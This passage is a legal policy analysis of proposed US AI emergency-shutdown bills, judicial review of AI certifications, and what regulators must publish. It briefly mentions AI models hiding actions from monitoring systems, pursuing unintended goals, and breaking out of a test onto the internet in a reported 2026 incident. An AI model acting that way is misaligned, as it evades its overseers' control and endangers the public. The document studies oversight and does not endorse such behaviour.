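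| Courts | D.C. district court, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Congress | Copy of the order within three days | A report, with no deadline |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Kill Switch Act's most serious fault is that its orders have no expiry date. An order stays in force until the Secretary lifts it or a court overturns it, and the bill sets no criteria for lifting it. If officials lose interest, the model stays off, whereas under FRONTIER the order ends if officials do nothing.

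Although the Kill Switch Act has fewer protections for developers on paper, a company could get before a judge more than a month sooner than under the other bill. The Act doesn't bar early review, so Larkspur could file in the D.C. Circuit on the first day, though the judges might prefer to wait a week for the department's answer to its petition.

Its trigger is narrower than FRONTIER's because officials must wait for an incident, which would be too late if the first one is a catastrophe. But it is also wider, because the incident can be minor. A model hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend would qualify, even if nobody was hurt. The order must at least be proportionate to the incident.

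The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) links the bill to the Hugging Face break-in, yet OpenAI could argue that its models were in a test when they broke out. The government would reply that the test ended when they reached the internet, and the bill should make that the rule. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to third parties, so it would seem to exclude a model that a developer kept for its own staff. FRONTIER, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

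FRONTIER should borrow two provisions from the Kill Switch Act. The first requires a developer under an order to preserve the model's weights and usage data, which a court will need later to judge whether the danger was real. The second requires the developer to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them. Under the Act, officials should also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. They should also consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital that uses a model for scheduling needs a fallback before the model is shut off.

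Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER also proposes corrective orders. A power to require a repair while the model keeps running would help when a fault is serious but not urgent, such as a filter that blocks most requests for help with malware but misses a known trick. Without that power, officials can only order a shutdown or ask the developer to make the repair. The developer should still get written reasons, a deadline it can meet and a right to contest the repair, since an expensive enough repair has the same effect as a shutdown.

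The SAFE AI Act was only an outline when its three sponsors announced it on 19 November, and they were still asking experts to comment on the text. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, it would include "targeted emergency authority" over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", along with due process. Requiring immediate danger sounds tighter than FRONTIER's definition, but the phrase comes from a press release and has no legal force. The Senate draft from September would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, Stan reported, but negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

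### Expiry by default or a vote of Congress

Under Section 8, an emergency order expires unless the Secretary acts. Congress must be sent only a copy of each order within three days, notice within seven days of its end, and a report on the use of the power every six months. Congress could set a stricter limit by making an order lapse after, say, 60 days unless both chambers voted to extend it.

There is a good argument for a legislative vote, because a model that has been offline for a year is under a ban that no legislator has approved. A vote would also force someone other than the Secretary to take responsibility. The Secretary who made the first finding also makes every later one, and officials rarely admit that their original judgement was wrong.

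But a vote on one company's model has all the faults of a vote on one company's certificate. The company could also argue that Congress was punishing it by name, which the Constitution forbids, although courts rejected that argument when Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, made it. And if Congress failed to vote, the developer would benefit. If the 60 days ran through the August recess, a dangerous model could come back online without anyone having decided that it was safe.

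Reversing the default, so that an order continues unless Congress votes to end it, mostly protects the executive. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

Expiry is the better rule for individual orders, provided that the number of renewals is limited. After one renewal, which takes Larkspur to day 225, the Secretary should bear the burden of proving to a judge that the danger continues. By then the department has had more than seven months to gather evidence, and if it still can't convince a court, its case is too weak to justify keeping a product off the market. Congress should vote on the power itself rather than on each order. Section 8 could expire after three years unless Congress re-enacted it, and members would have six of the Secretary's reports on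 how officials had used it.

### What "the only federal route" covers

Subsection (l) makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to stop or limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use an older statute for that purpose unless it expressly referred to section 8. If they tried, the restriction would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the D.C. district court.

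This responds to a common complaint about the June export controls. LawAI, a legal research institute, said improvising without due process was a serious problem, even if the decision was justified. Section 8 would give officials a power meant for frontier models and a procedure for using it.

However, the exclusivity depends on the reason for the restriction, so a Secretary who wants to avoid section 8's hearing, time limits and reports to Congress has a motive to describe a safety worry as an export problem. Commerce could cite the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as it did in June. The developer could sue, because the rule also applies where catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the reason, but it would have to prove officials' real reasons, perhaps from a letter with few details.

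Officials could also restrict models on other grounds. Section 8 does not limit action against a model that might cause $900 million of damage, because that falls short of the definition, so officials could restrict it under any other law that allows it. The Defense Department could still designate a developer a supply-chain risk over a contract dispute. Informal pressure is the hardest to limit. A White House request like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 might count as an action with the purpose of limiting a model, but making it "unenforceable" would have no effect, because officials had no law to enforce.

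Congress could close most of this gap by requiring written findings, a hearing and an expiry date for any federal order that takes a frontier model off the US market for safety or national security reasons, whichever statute the order cites. Ordinary export licensing could continue for model weights sent abroad, because it does not deprive American customers of a service.

Subsection (l) binds only federal officials, not the states. Section 9 would bar states from adding their own duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It does not mention shutdown orders, so the power that California's governor recommended might survive, but a state rule that made release depend on an outside safety certificate would not. A developer could then defeat a federal order and still face a California order with different grounds, deadlines and judges. The SAFE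 AI Act's sponsors openly accept that possibility because they want federal law to set a minimum and let states go further.

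## Setting the terms of judicial review

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer challenge an emergency order in court, but it provides no way to challenge a decision not to issue one. Suppose an independent verification organisation (IVO) tells the Commerce Secretary that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary does nothing. The developer has no reason to complain, and under current US law probably nobody else could get a court to review the Secretary's inaction.

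The drafter of an AI statute has to decide which acts people can challenge, who can sue, how soon, in which court, how closely judges examine the decision, and what judges can order. Where the statute doesn't settle these questions, US courts apply the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 and the cases that interpret it. Those defaults serve companies well but do much less for people endangered by a careless approval.

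### Acts open to challenge

Under the APA, courts can review most final decisions by federal agencies. The main exception for safety regulators comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the FDA to act against the use of lethal-injection drugs that it had not approved for executions. The FDA declined, and the Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

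Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency deciding whether to enforce has to weigh its staff, budget and chances of winning, which it knows better than a judge does. He added that a refusal to enforce coerces nobody and resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but thought the presumption was a mistake. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring substantially to the agency's priorities.

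Rehnquist contrasted the case with an earlier one about a motorway through a park in Memphis. The statute in that case provided that the Transportation Secretary "shall not approve" such a road unless no feasible alternative existed, so judges had a standard to apply. Congress can also supply a standard for enforcement. A law on union elections required the Labor Secretary to investigate complaints and to sue if he found probable cause, and the Court had allowed a union member to challenge a refusal to sue.

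The choice between "may" and "shall" therefore affects what a court can enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order but "shall" rescind it once the developer meets the criteria, so a court can compel the Secretary to rescind an order but not to issue one. Congress could make inaction easier to review by requiring the Secretary to answer every IVO referral in writing within, say, ten days, and to act if the Secretary finds an imminent risk. The Secretary would still judge the risk, but a court could check that the Secretary had considered it.

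The same problem affects certificates that turn out to be mistaken. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, when the nuclear regulator's refusal to take enforcement action was challenged, an appeals court dismissed the challenge because neither the statute nor the agency's own rules set a sufficient standard. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* (2014), another appeals court upheld the FDA's decision not to withdraw approval from potentially dangerous animal drugs. The agency had proposed withdrawing some of those approvals in 1977.

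Much of the evidence about an AI model arrives after release, when millions of people start using it. A statute should therefore list the findings that oblige the regulator to reopen a certificate. If the statute only permits reopening, the regulator can ignore new evidence without much risk of losing in court.

Private assessors create a further gap, because the APA covers only government authorities. A court could review the official decision to license an IVO, but not the IVO's favourable assessment of a model. If a named official had to accept or reject each assessment and give reasons, courts could review that decision.

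### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant's action caused or will probably cause, and that a court order could remedy. A company whose application the regulator has refused meets this test easily. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how hard the test can be for everyone else to meet.

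Four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone and its later decisions to relax the conditions of use. They did not prescribe the drug, but argued that they would have to treat women who suffered complications. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because the links between the FDA's decisions and the doctors' injuries were too speculative. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that otherwise an emergency doctor could challenge a higher speed limit because it might bring in more crash victims.

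The associations also pointed to the money they spent studying the drug and campaigning against the FDA's decisions. Kavanaugh replied that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing". He wrote that some disputes belong to the political process, so the possibility that nobody else could sue did not give the associations standing either.

This reasoning causes particular problems in lawsuits about AI. A plaintiff generally cannot rely on guesses about what independent people will do, yet the danger from a model that is good at hacking depends on what criminals do with it. A hospital might show that it faces constant attacks and that the new model makes them easier, but it would struggle to show that someone will probably use that model to attack it.

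Statistics have occasionally helped groups bring a challenge in court. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because two to four of its nearly 500,000 members could be expected to develop skin cancer as a result. Three years later the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from probability in a case about national forests. In any case, nobody can yet calculate how many members of a group an AI model will injure.

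Location also helps outsiders bring a case. Environmental groups and a Colorado county were able to challenge the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah (*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2025). A railway's neighbours can point to the trains and pollution it will bring. A model that anyone can use over the internet endangers people everywhere by a small and unknown amount, so no group is clearly more exposed than the rest.

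Under the *Alliance* opinion, competitors and customers can still sometimes sue over the regulation of another company if it costs them money. A rival that spent months on safety tests might therefore challenge a certificate that let Larkspur, the fictional developer from the emergency-order example, skip them. The rival would also have to persuade the court that its commercial interest was among those the statute protects. Relying on rivals is risky, because a rival will attack a sound certificate as readily as a bad one if it expects to gain customers. It also has no reason to attack a lax practice that benefits it too.

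### When and where to sue

A developer can't challenge a decision until the regulator makes one. If the regulator delays acting on an application, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court order it to act, but judges tend to tolerate delay unless Congress has set a deadline. The statute should set a deadline and let the developer go to court if the regulator misses it. Granting the certificate automatically at the deadline would be worse, because a dangerous model could be approved just because staff had fallen behind.

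A plaintiff has six years to bring most suits under the APA, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that this period begins only when the agency's action injures that plaintiff. Regulatory statutes often shorten the period to about 60 days from the decision. That is enough time for a developer, which knows at once that it has lost, but a member of the public may not learn of the danger until a year later. The Clean Air Act addresses this by allowing a new 60-day period when new grounds for a challenge arise, and an AI statute should do the same.

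Unless the law specifies which court hears a challenge, plaintiffs look for a friendly judge. The mifepristone plaintiffs sued in a division of a Texas federal court where one judge heard nearly all the civil cases. In 2023 he effectively ordered the drug off the market nationwide, but the Supreme Court suspended his order. The FRONTIER Act sends lawsuits over emergency orders to a single court in Washington, but not lawsuits over the regulator's other decisions.

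Challenges to certificates should go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judges review an agency's decision using the documents the agency had at the time, so they seldom need a trial, and starting in an appeals court removes one round of litigation. Challenges to nuclear licences already go directly to federal appeals courts.

### How closely judges look

The usual test is whether a decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said that an agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. In that case, the government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted the belts would work, without properly considering whether to require airbags alone.

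Judges consider the reasons the agency gave when it decided, not reasons its lawyers think of later. This makes it harder to disguise a favour or a grudge as a safety decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. But the challengers had obtained internal documents that plaintiffs rarely see when they contest an agency's decision.

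U.S. courts defer most to an agency's **scientific predictions**, a rule that comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that sealed nuclear waste would never leak from permanent storage. An appeals court objected that this kept uncertainty about leaks from affecting any individual licence. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

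An AI regulator will quote that phrase whenever someone challenges its forecast of what a model can do. But O'Connor had other reasons to uphold the Commission's assumption. The assumption served a limited purpose, and the Commission had deliberately overestimated other releases in the same table by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before workers sealed the site. The Commission had also disclosed the main ways its prediction could fail, including geological faults, a meteor strike and human intrusion, and called the evidence for finding a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

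A regulator that certifies a model without disclosing similar doubts has a weaker claim to the same deference. The statute should make disclosure of uncertainty a condition of certification, so that a court can cancel a certificate that lacks this disclosure without deciding whether the regulator's prediction is right. The nuclear case also shows the limits of deference to forecasts. More than 40 years later, the United States has no permanent repository for commercial reactor waste, so the assumption remains untested.

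Courts no longer give agencies such deference on **the meaning of the law**. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that courts "may not defer" to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, as the AI Now Institute explains, so judges must now find the best reading themselves.

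A vague definition of AI therefore leaves courts to decide much of the regulator's jurisdiction. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines AI to include any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human" and techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The second phrase could describe credit-scoring software or a spam filter. Under *Chevron*, a regulator that wanted to cover credit scoring needed only a reasonable reading of the definition. Now it has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one, and different courts may disagree for years.

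Holding the regulator to the statutory definition of "AI" helps keep it from stretching the term to cover ordinary software, but also makes it harder for the regulator to follow the technology when a new kind of system fits the old wording badly. A compute threshold avoids some of this problem because operations can be counted, but it still leaves legal questions. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't specify whether to include the computing used to generate synthetic training data. A developer just below the threshold would have good reason to take that question to court.

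Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, and judges will respect the agency's definition within the limits Congress sets. The AI Now Institute recommends that an AI statute empower the agency to interpret any ambiguity in it. That is probably too broad, and the institute warns that a court might find Congress had given away its power to legislate. Congress would be safer naming particular terms, such as "frontier model" and "substantial modification", and stating what the definitions must achieve. The statute should also explicitly grant the power to refuse or stop a model, because the Court requires clear authorisation for powers of vast economic and political significance.

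**Agencies' judgments about how much to investigate** have recently gained more protection from judicial review. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a Utah railway, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of an environmental study, provided they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Glicksman (2025) contrasts this deference with the distrust of agencies behind *Loper Bright*.

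The railway decision concerns a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not forbid harmful projects. It is unclear how far judges will extend the ruling to a law that instead bars certification of unsafe models. Even for environmental cases, Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or created a new one.

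If judges extend it, rushed certification will be hard to challenge, because cutting tests short is a choice about the depth of the agency's inquiry. Congress can prevent this by writing the minimum tests into the statute or requiring the regulator to set them by rule. A judge with no training in machine learning can't tell whether five weeks of testing were enough, but can easily see that they fell short of a required twelve.

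### What a court can order

A court that finds a refusal to grant a licence unlawful usually cancels it and sends the application back to the agency. It rarely orders the agency to grant the licence, so the agency may refuse the developer again for better reasons.

A court can cancel an unlawful approval, or send it back to the regulator while leaving it in force. Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* suggests that the railway ruling could be read as endorsing the second practice. Leaving the approval in force makes sense when the regulator has made a small paperwork mistake and hospitals already depend on the model, but it makes little sense when the regulator skipped the test that would have shown whether the model was safe. In that case, the statute should suspend the approval until the regulator completes the test, unless the regulator can show that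 suspension would be more dangerous.

A court order does little once a developer has published a model's weights. If a developer plans to publish them, the model's certificate should take effect only after a waiting period, perhaps 30 days, in which someone can ask a court to suspend it. That delay would be small compared with how long copies of the weights will circulate.

### One certification, challenged from both sides

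Suppose Congress passes a law under which the regulator "shall not certify" a frontier model unless its safeguards will withstand realistic attacks. Anyone with standing can challenge a decision in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Larkspur, an AI developer, applies to release a new model, and the regulator's staff plan twelve weeks of tests. After five weeks, the safeguards have blocked 96 percent of attacks. The director stops the tests and issues a decision on 1 March.

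In the first version, the director refuses the certificate. Larkspur sues the next day, and nobody disputes its standing. Its argument that 96 percent is good enough will probably fail because the judges will defer to the director's prediction. It also argues that "realistic attacks" cannot include attackers with far more computing power than any known criminal group. The judges decide that question themselves because it concerns the meaning of the statute. Finally, Larkspur complains that the director never explained why the tests stopped early. If either of the last two arguments succeeds, the regulator has to decide again.

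In the second version, the director grants the certificate on the same evidence. A hospital group sues with the same complaint about the seven missing weeks. The judges may never consider the complaint, because the hospitals cannot show that an attack with this model is likely. A public-interest organisation fails for the same reason. A state government might do better if it can document the cost of protecting its own computer systems and connect that cost to this certificate.

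In September, criminals use the model to lock a hospital's patient records. The hospital now has an injury, but the 60 days ended on 30 April. It asks the regulator to withdraw the certificate, and the regulator declines. Under *Heckler*, a court will probably refuse to review that decision. The hospital could sue Larkspur for damages, but winning would not remove the certificate.

| | Refusal, challenged by Larkspur | Approval, challenged by the hospitals |
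|---|---|---|
| Standing | Clear from the refusal | Doubtful until an attack, and perhaps afterwards |
| Deadline | Easy to meet | Passes before the harm occurs |
| Evidence available | Its own model and tests, and the refusal letter | Whatever the regulator publishes |
| Best argument | The director misread the statute | The director stopped the tests early |
| Judges' deference | None on the legal question | Possibly substantial |
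| Likely result of winning | A new decision | More tests or better reasons, perhaps with the model still on sale |

The director made the same mistake in both versions, but will probably have to defend it in court only after a refusal. A director who wants to avoid court therefore has a reason to approve. This partly offsets the fear of public blame that pushes officials towards refusal, but it is a poor way to balance the two errors because it rewards officials for approving without enough evidence.

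### Challenges in the EU

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs lawsuits against the European Commission. If the Commission restricts a developer's model under the AI Act, the developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, broke the law in some other way or misused its powers. Misuse of powers covers a regulator that acts out of favouritism or revenge, though it is hard to prove.

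Challenging a decision in the EU courts does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension. On complex technical matters, EU judges generally check for manifest errors rather than redo the regulator's assessment. But the AI Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Outsiders who challenge a decision addressed to somebody else must show that it concerns them directly and individually, a test that is in some ways stricter than the American one. In the leading case, from 1963, a German importer of clementines could not challenge a Commission decision that kept customs duties high, because anyone could enter the clementine trade. Under this test, outsiders usually cannot challenge a decision over a danger that affects everyone.

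But the treaty also lets national governments, the European Parliament and the Council sue without showing any interest of their own. If the Commission lifted a restriction on a dangerous model without adequate reasons, Ireland could challenge the decision even if no Irish citizen could. However, the EU doesn't require general-purpose models to be approved before release, so there is often no decision to annul. Private parties can rarely use an action for failure to act to make the Commission exercise a discretionary power.

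For high-risk systems that need outside assessment, Article 44 of the AI Act requires "an appeal procedure" against the decisions of notified bodies, including those on certificates they have issued. This closes the gap that private assessors leave in American law. But the article doesn't specify who can appeal, to whom or how quickly. The Commission's 2021 proposal offered the procedure to parties with a "legitimate interest", but the final text dropped those words. Manufacturers seldom object to their own certificates, so the reference to issued certificates suggests that others might be able to appeal, but doesn't guarantee it.

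### Giving the public a way in

A clause allowing any citizen to challenge a certificate would not by itself let every citizen sue in US federal court, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive. A plaintiff would still need a concrete injury.

Congress can do more to help states challenge the regulator, because they run hospitals, police forces and benefit systems and can often document their own costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general can opt in to receive assessment reports and can sue developers that break the verification rules. The bill could also give them an express right to challenge the federal regulator's decisions. They would still have to show injury, and judges have lately been wary of states as plaintiffs. The Supreme Court refused to let Missouri and other states join the mifepristone case before it, according to the docket in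 Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

Most state attorneys general are elected politicians, and some would sue to embarrass a president from the other party. This drawback is tolerable if the court can dismiss weak cases quickly.

A right to information gives outsiders another route to court. In *Alliance*, Kavanaugh noted that the associations had not claimed an injury from being denied information or cited a law requiring the FDA to give them information on request. If an AI statute entitled the public to the record behind each certificate, someone the regulator refused could probably sue to obtain it. The court could order disclosure, but that order would not cancel the certificate.

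An appeal inside the executive branch is more promising for public-interest groups. The constitutional rules on standing bind federal courts, not agencies, so Congress could create a review panel that any qualified group could petition. The panel would read the full record, including confidential tests, and could send a certificate back for more work. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its members, but doing so would attract more attention than quietly approving a model. The nuclear regulator already lets people request a hearing if a licence may affect their interests.

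EU environmental rules offer a model for deciding which groups can seek review. Qualifying organisations can ask an EU institution to review its own decision, then challenge the answer in court. Since April 2023, groups of at least 4,000 people from at least five member states have also been able to petition for a review. A similar threshold for challenging AI certificates would keep out individual grievances without requiring anyone to wait for an injury.

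Some judicial review cases will depend on evidence that few judges can evaluate. A specialist AI court could build expertise, but it would hear few cases, and the same developers and government lawyers would appear in most of them, so its judges might come to share their assumptions. Sending the cases to one existing court and paying for technical advisers would be simpler. The court should put the advisers' advice in writing and let both sides respond, because otherwise an adviser's mistake could decide the case without anyone noticing.

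The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any action that restricts a model, whatever authority officials rely on. It does not ask for the same review of approvals. This focus on restrictions is understandable after the summer of 2026, but a statute that followed it would strengthen the side that already has access to the courts.

### Would more lawsuits mean more delay?

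The objection is that opponents will use lawsuits to delay useful products, and the record of big projects supports it. Federal officials approved the Utah railway in December 2021, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the challenge until May 2025. The agency had lost in the appeals court despite an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. Officials who expect a lawsuit over every omission will write long studies, and applicants have to wait for them.

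A lawsuit can stop construction of a railway without any order from a judge, because lenders may not finance the project while a court might cancel its permit. But an AI developer has already built its model when it applies for a certificate, and can release it the day it receives the certificate. Mifepristone stayed on sale from the filing of the lawsuit in November 2022 to the ruling in June 2024, because the Supreme Court suspended the order against it.

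A lawsuit delays a certified model mainly when a court suspends the certificate or when the regulator slows its reviews because it expects to be sued. The statute can limit suspensions by requiring the challenger to first show a strong case and a serious danger. If challengers have 60 days to sue and the court has 120 days to rule, a challenge would end within about six months, and the model would normally stay on sale during that time.

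Six months is also long enough for the developer to replace the model, so the ruling may come too late to affect that model. The ruling would still be useful if the next model relied on the same tests, so the court should be able to finish a case about a regulator's method even after the developer has withdrawn the product.

Slower reviews are harder to prevent. Clear minimum tests would help, because staff could show that they had completed the required list and would have less reason to document every conceivable risk. Some extra delay would remain. That delay is worth accepting for irreversible approvals but not for minor updates to models already on the market, so the statute could allow outside challenges only for new models and major changes.

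### Evidence the challenger cannot see

Court review works poorly when the government's evidence is secret. Tests of an AI model's hacking ability or weapons knowledge are often classified, as are the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. A judge can read them in private but hears only the government's explanation of what they mean. If the judge must also defer to the government's predictions at the frontiers of science, the judge will usually accept the government's account.

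In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. If the unclassified file on an AI model contains only a sentence about "national security risks", the developer has little to answer, though it can at least examine its own model.

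The FRONTIER Act appears to go further, because it requires the Secretary to hand over the evidence at a hearing on a provisional order and states no exception for classified material. Elsewhere the bill lets the Secretary redact published orders and send classified annexes to Congress. The government would probably argue that existing secrecy laws still apply at the hearing. Congress should specify in the bill whether they do, or the first developer to need the evidence will spend its 45 days arguing about access to it.

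British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party after seeing the material. This is a serious handicap in an AI case, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain why a test gave a misleading result. A technical expert with security clearance, independent of both sides, should therefore work with the advocate and be able to rerun the test.

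The government should also have to give the developer an unclassified summary that identifies the capability at issue and the general method of testing. A developer told that its model had failed a test of intrusions into power grids could begin looking for the fault, and attackers would learn little from the same information.

Secrecy does even more to protect a bad approval. A hospital challenging a certificate has no access to the model's internal tests, so it cannot point to a suspicious result in them. It may not even know that the regulator stopped testing early.

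## Deciding what the regulator must publish

A hospital can complain about seven missing weeks of tests only if it knows they are missing. Courts and legislators also depend on what the regulator discloses. Officials who can choose what to publish will tend to pick whatever makes them look careful, so the founding statute should list the documents the regulator must publish.

Each kind of document allows a different check. The table uses the version of the Larkspur example in which the director stopped the tests after five weeks and granted the certificate, and criminals later used the model against a hospital.

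| Document | What an outsider can check | In Larkspur's case |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Whether similar models get similar treatment | What counts as a "realistic attack" |
| Reasons for the decision | Whether the decision follows from the evidence | Why the director stopped the tests early |
| Test results | Whether staff finished the tests, and how narrowly the model passed | Safeguards blocked 96 percent of attacks |
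| Staff dissents | Whether managers overruled the people who ran the tests | A tester's request for the other seven weeks |
| Contacts with applicants | Whether a call or meeting came just before a change of course | Any call from Larkspur in the fifth week |
| Incident reports | Whether certified models cause harm that the tests missed | The attack on the hospital |
| Reviews of failures | Whether the fault lay in the model, the test or the decision | Whether the missing tests would have found the weakness |

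The regulator should publish a log of its contacts with applicants, their rivals and the White House. Drafters can easily overlook these contacts, but they are often the best evidence of favouritism. After the June export controls, a congressman had to ask an official whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had affected the decision. A public log would have shown who called and when, though not whether the call influenced the decision.

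Scherer would require his board to publish its certification standards, but not to explain why it granted a particular certificate. The FDA has to explain its approvals of new drugs, which makes it the better model.

### What the FDA publishes

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its review documents within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The documents include a summary of the conclusions reached by each group of specialists, such as the statisticians and the toxicologists. The summary must record disagreements within the review team and explain how officials resolved them. A senior official who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review, and managers may not alter a scientist's review once it is final. The published file usually includes minutes of the agency's meetings with the company, so a reader can compare the evidence the FDA asked for with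 the evidence it accepted.

When the FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016, it published the memos from both sides of an internal dispute over the decision. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, and the agency's reviewers thought the evidence too weak. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. Ellis Unger, a senior official who agreed with the reviewers, appealed to the commissioner, who let Woodcock's decision stand. The memos came out too late to change the decision, but doctors and insurers could read Unger's objections before deciding whether to prescribe or pay for the drug. A hospital choosing an AI model could use a published dissent in the same way.

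For some drugs, the FDA also posts briefing papers and then holds a public meeting where outside experts advise it. This is the only part of the process that lets outsiders object before the FDA decides, but officials usually choose which drugs go to a meeting.

Until recently the FDA published far less about refusals. When it declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. Its rules generally stopped it from even confirming that an unapproved application existed unless the company had already done so. In July 2025 it released more than 200 of these letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. That September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly.

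FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases and found that the press releases covered only 14 percent of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its press release. An AI developer has the same incentive to leave things out when it tells investors that the regulator has refused it.

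Publishing refusals would also help companies challenge wrongful ones. If the regulator had accepted a weakness in a rival's model a month before refusing Larkspur for the same weakness, Larkspur could point to both decisions.

The FDA still redacts trade secrets, such as manufacturing methods, and confidential commercial information from what it publishes. It generally discloses nothing about applications under review, and it does not publish the patient-level data its staff analyse. Outsiders can therefore check the reviewers' reasoning more easily than their calculations.

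An AI regulator would also need an exception for refusal letters that explain how testers got past a model's safeguards, because these could help criminals if the same method works on models already on sale. The regulator should publish the outcome and general reason at once, and the details after developers have had time to fix the fault.

### Reports after a failure

Scherer would also require his proposed agency to learn from mistakes by publishing a report whenever someone wins a negligence suit over the design of a certified system. The reports would be like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States.

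About 30 days after a major accident, the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report of the facts. The manufacturer, the airline and the aviation regulator can supply technical experts to the investigation, but not lawyers. The board later opens a public file of evidence, and its members vote on the probable cause, typically one to two years after the accident. In the final report, the board often recommends that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, make changes. The FAA does not have to adopt the recommendations, but the Transportation Department must respond to them within 90 days.

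Two features make it easier for the NTSB to be candid. It is separate from the FAA, which issues certificates, so it can blame an accident on a bad certificate without blaming itself. The law also bars parties from using its reports as evidence in damages suits, although victims can still use much of the underlying factual material.

Scherer's version loses the first of these advantages, because the agency that certified the system would also investigate its failure. It also requires a report only after a negligence suit succeeds, which can take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. If the developer settles, the agency owes no report, and companies have most reason to settle the cases that would embarrass them.

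A serious incident should trigger the report instead, whether or not anyone sues. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests that investigators can work quickly, since AI systems leave detailed records. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the federal model review, recounts that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work the same day. All this took roughly six weeks. But OpenAI had invited both organisations in, and a company with more to hide might not.

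The statute should give a separate investigator access to the model, its logs and the certification file, and require it to report preliminary facts within 30 days and in full within about six months. After *Slaughter*, the investigator would have a better chance than the regulator of keeping legal protection from dismissal, because it would only investigate and report.

### What should stay secret, and who can check it

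Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could copy a training method from a detailed safety report, and a hostile government could use a list of a model's weaknesses. Tests also lose their value once later models can train on the questions.

Scherer mentions the opposite approach, "AI sunshine laws" that would make developers publish code and specifications so that the public could look for dangers. That might work for software that ranks job applicants, but the most revealing disclosure for a frontier model would be its weights, and publishing those would release the model to everyone.

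A regulator can keep its tests secret without keeping the whole process secret. De Mooy argues that classification should protect technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. She wants yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and what their outcomes were, along with prompt public notice of any restriction. The regulator could also publish test questions once it stops using them, so that outsiders could judge whether the tests were any good.

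For the rest, a statute can combine several tools:

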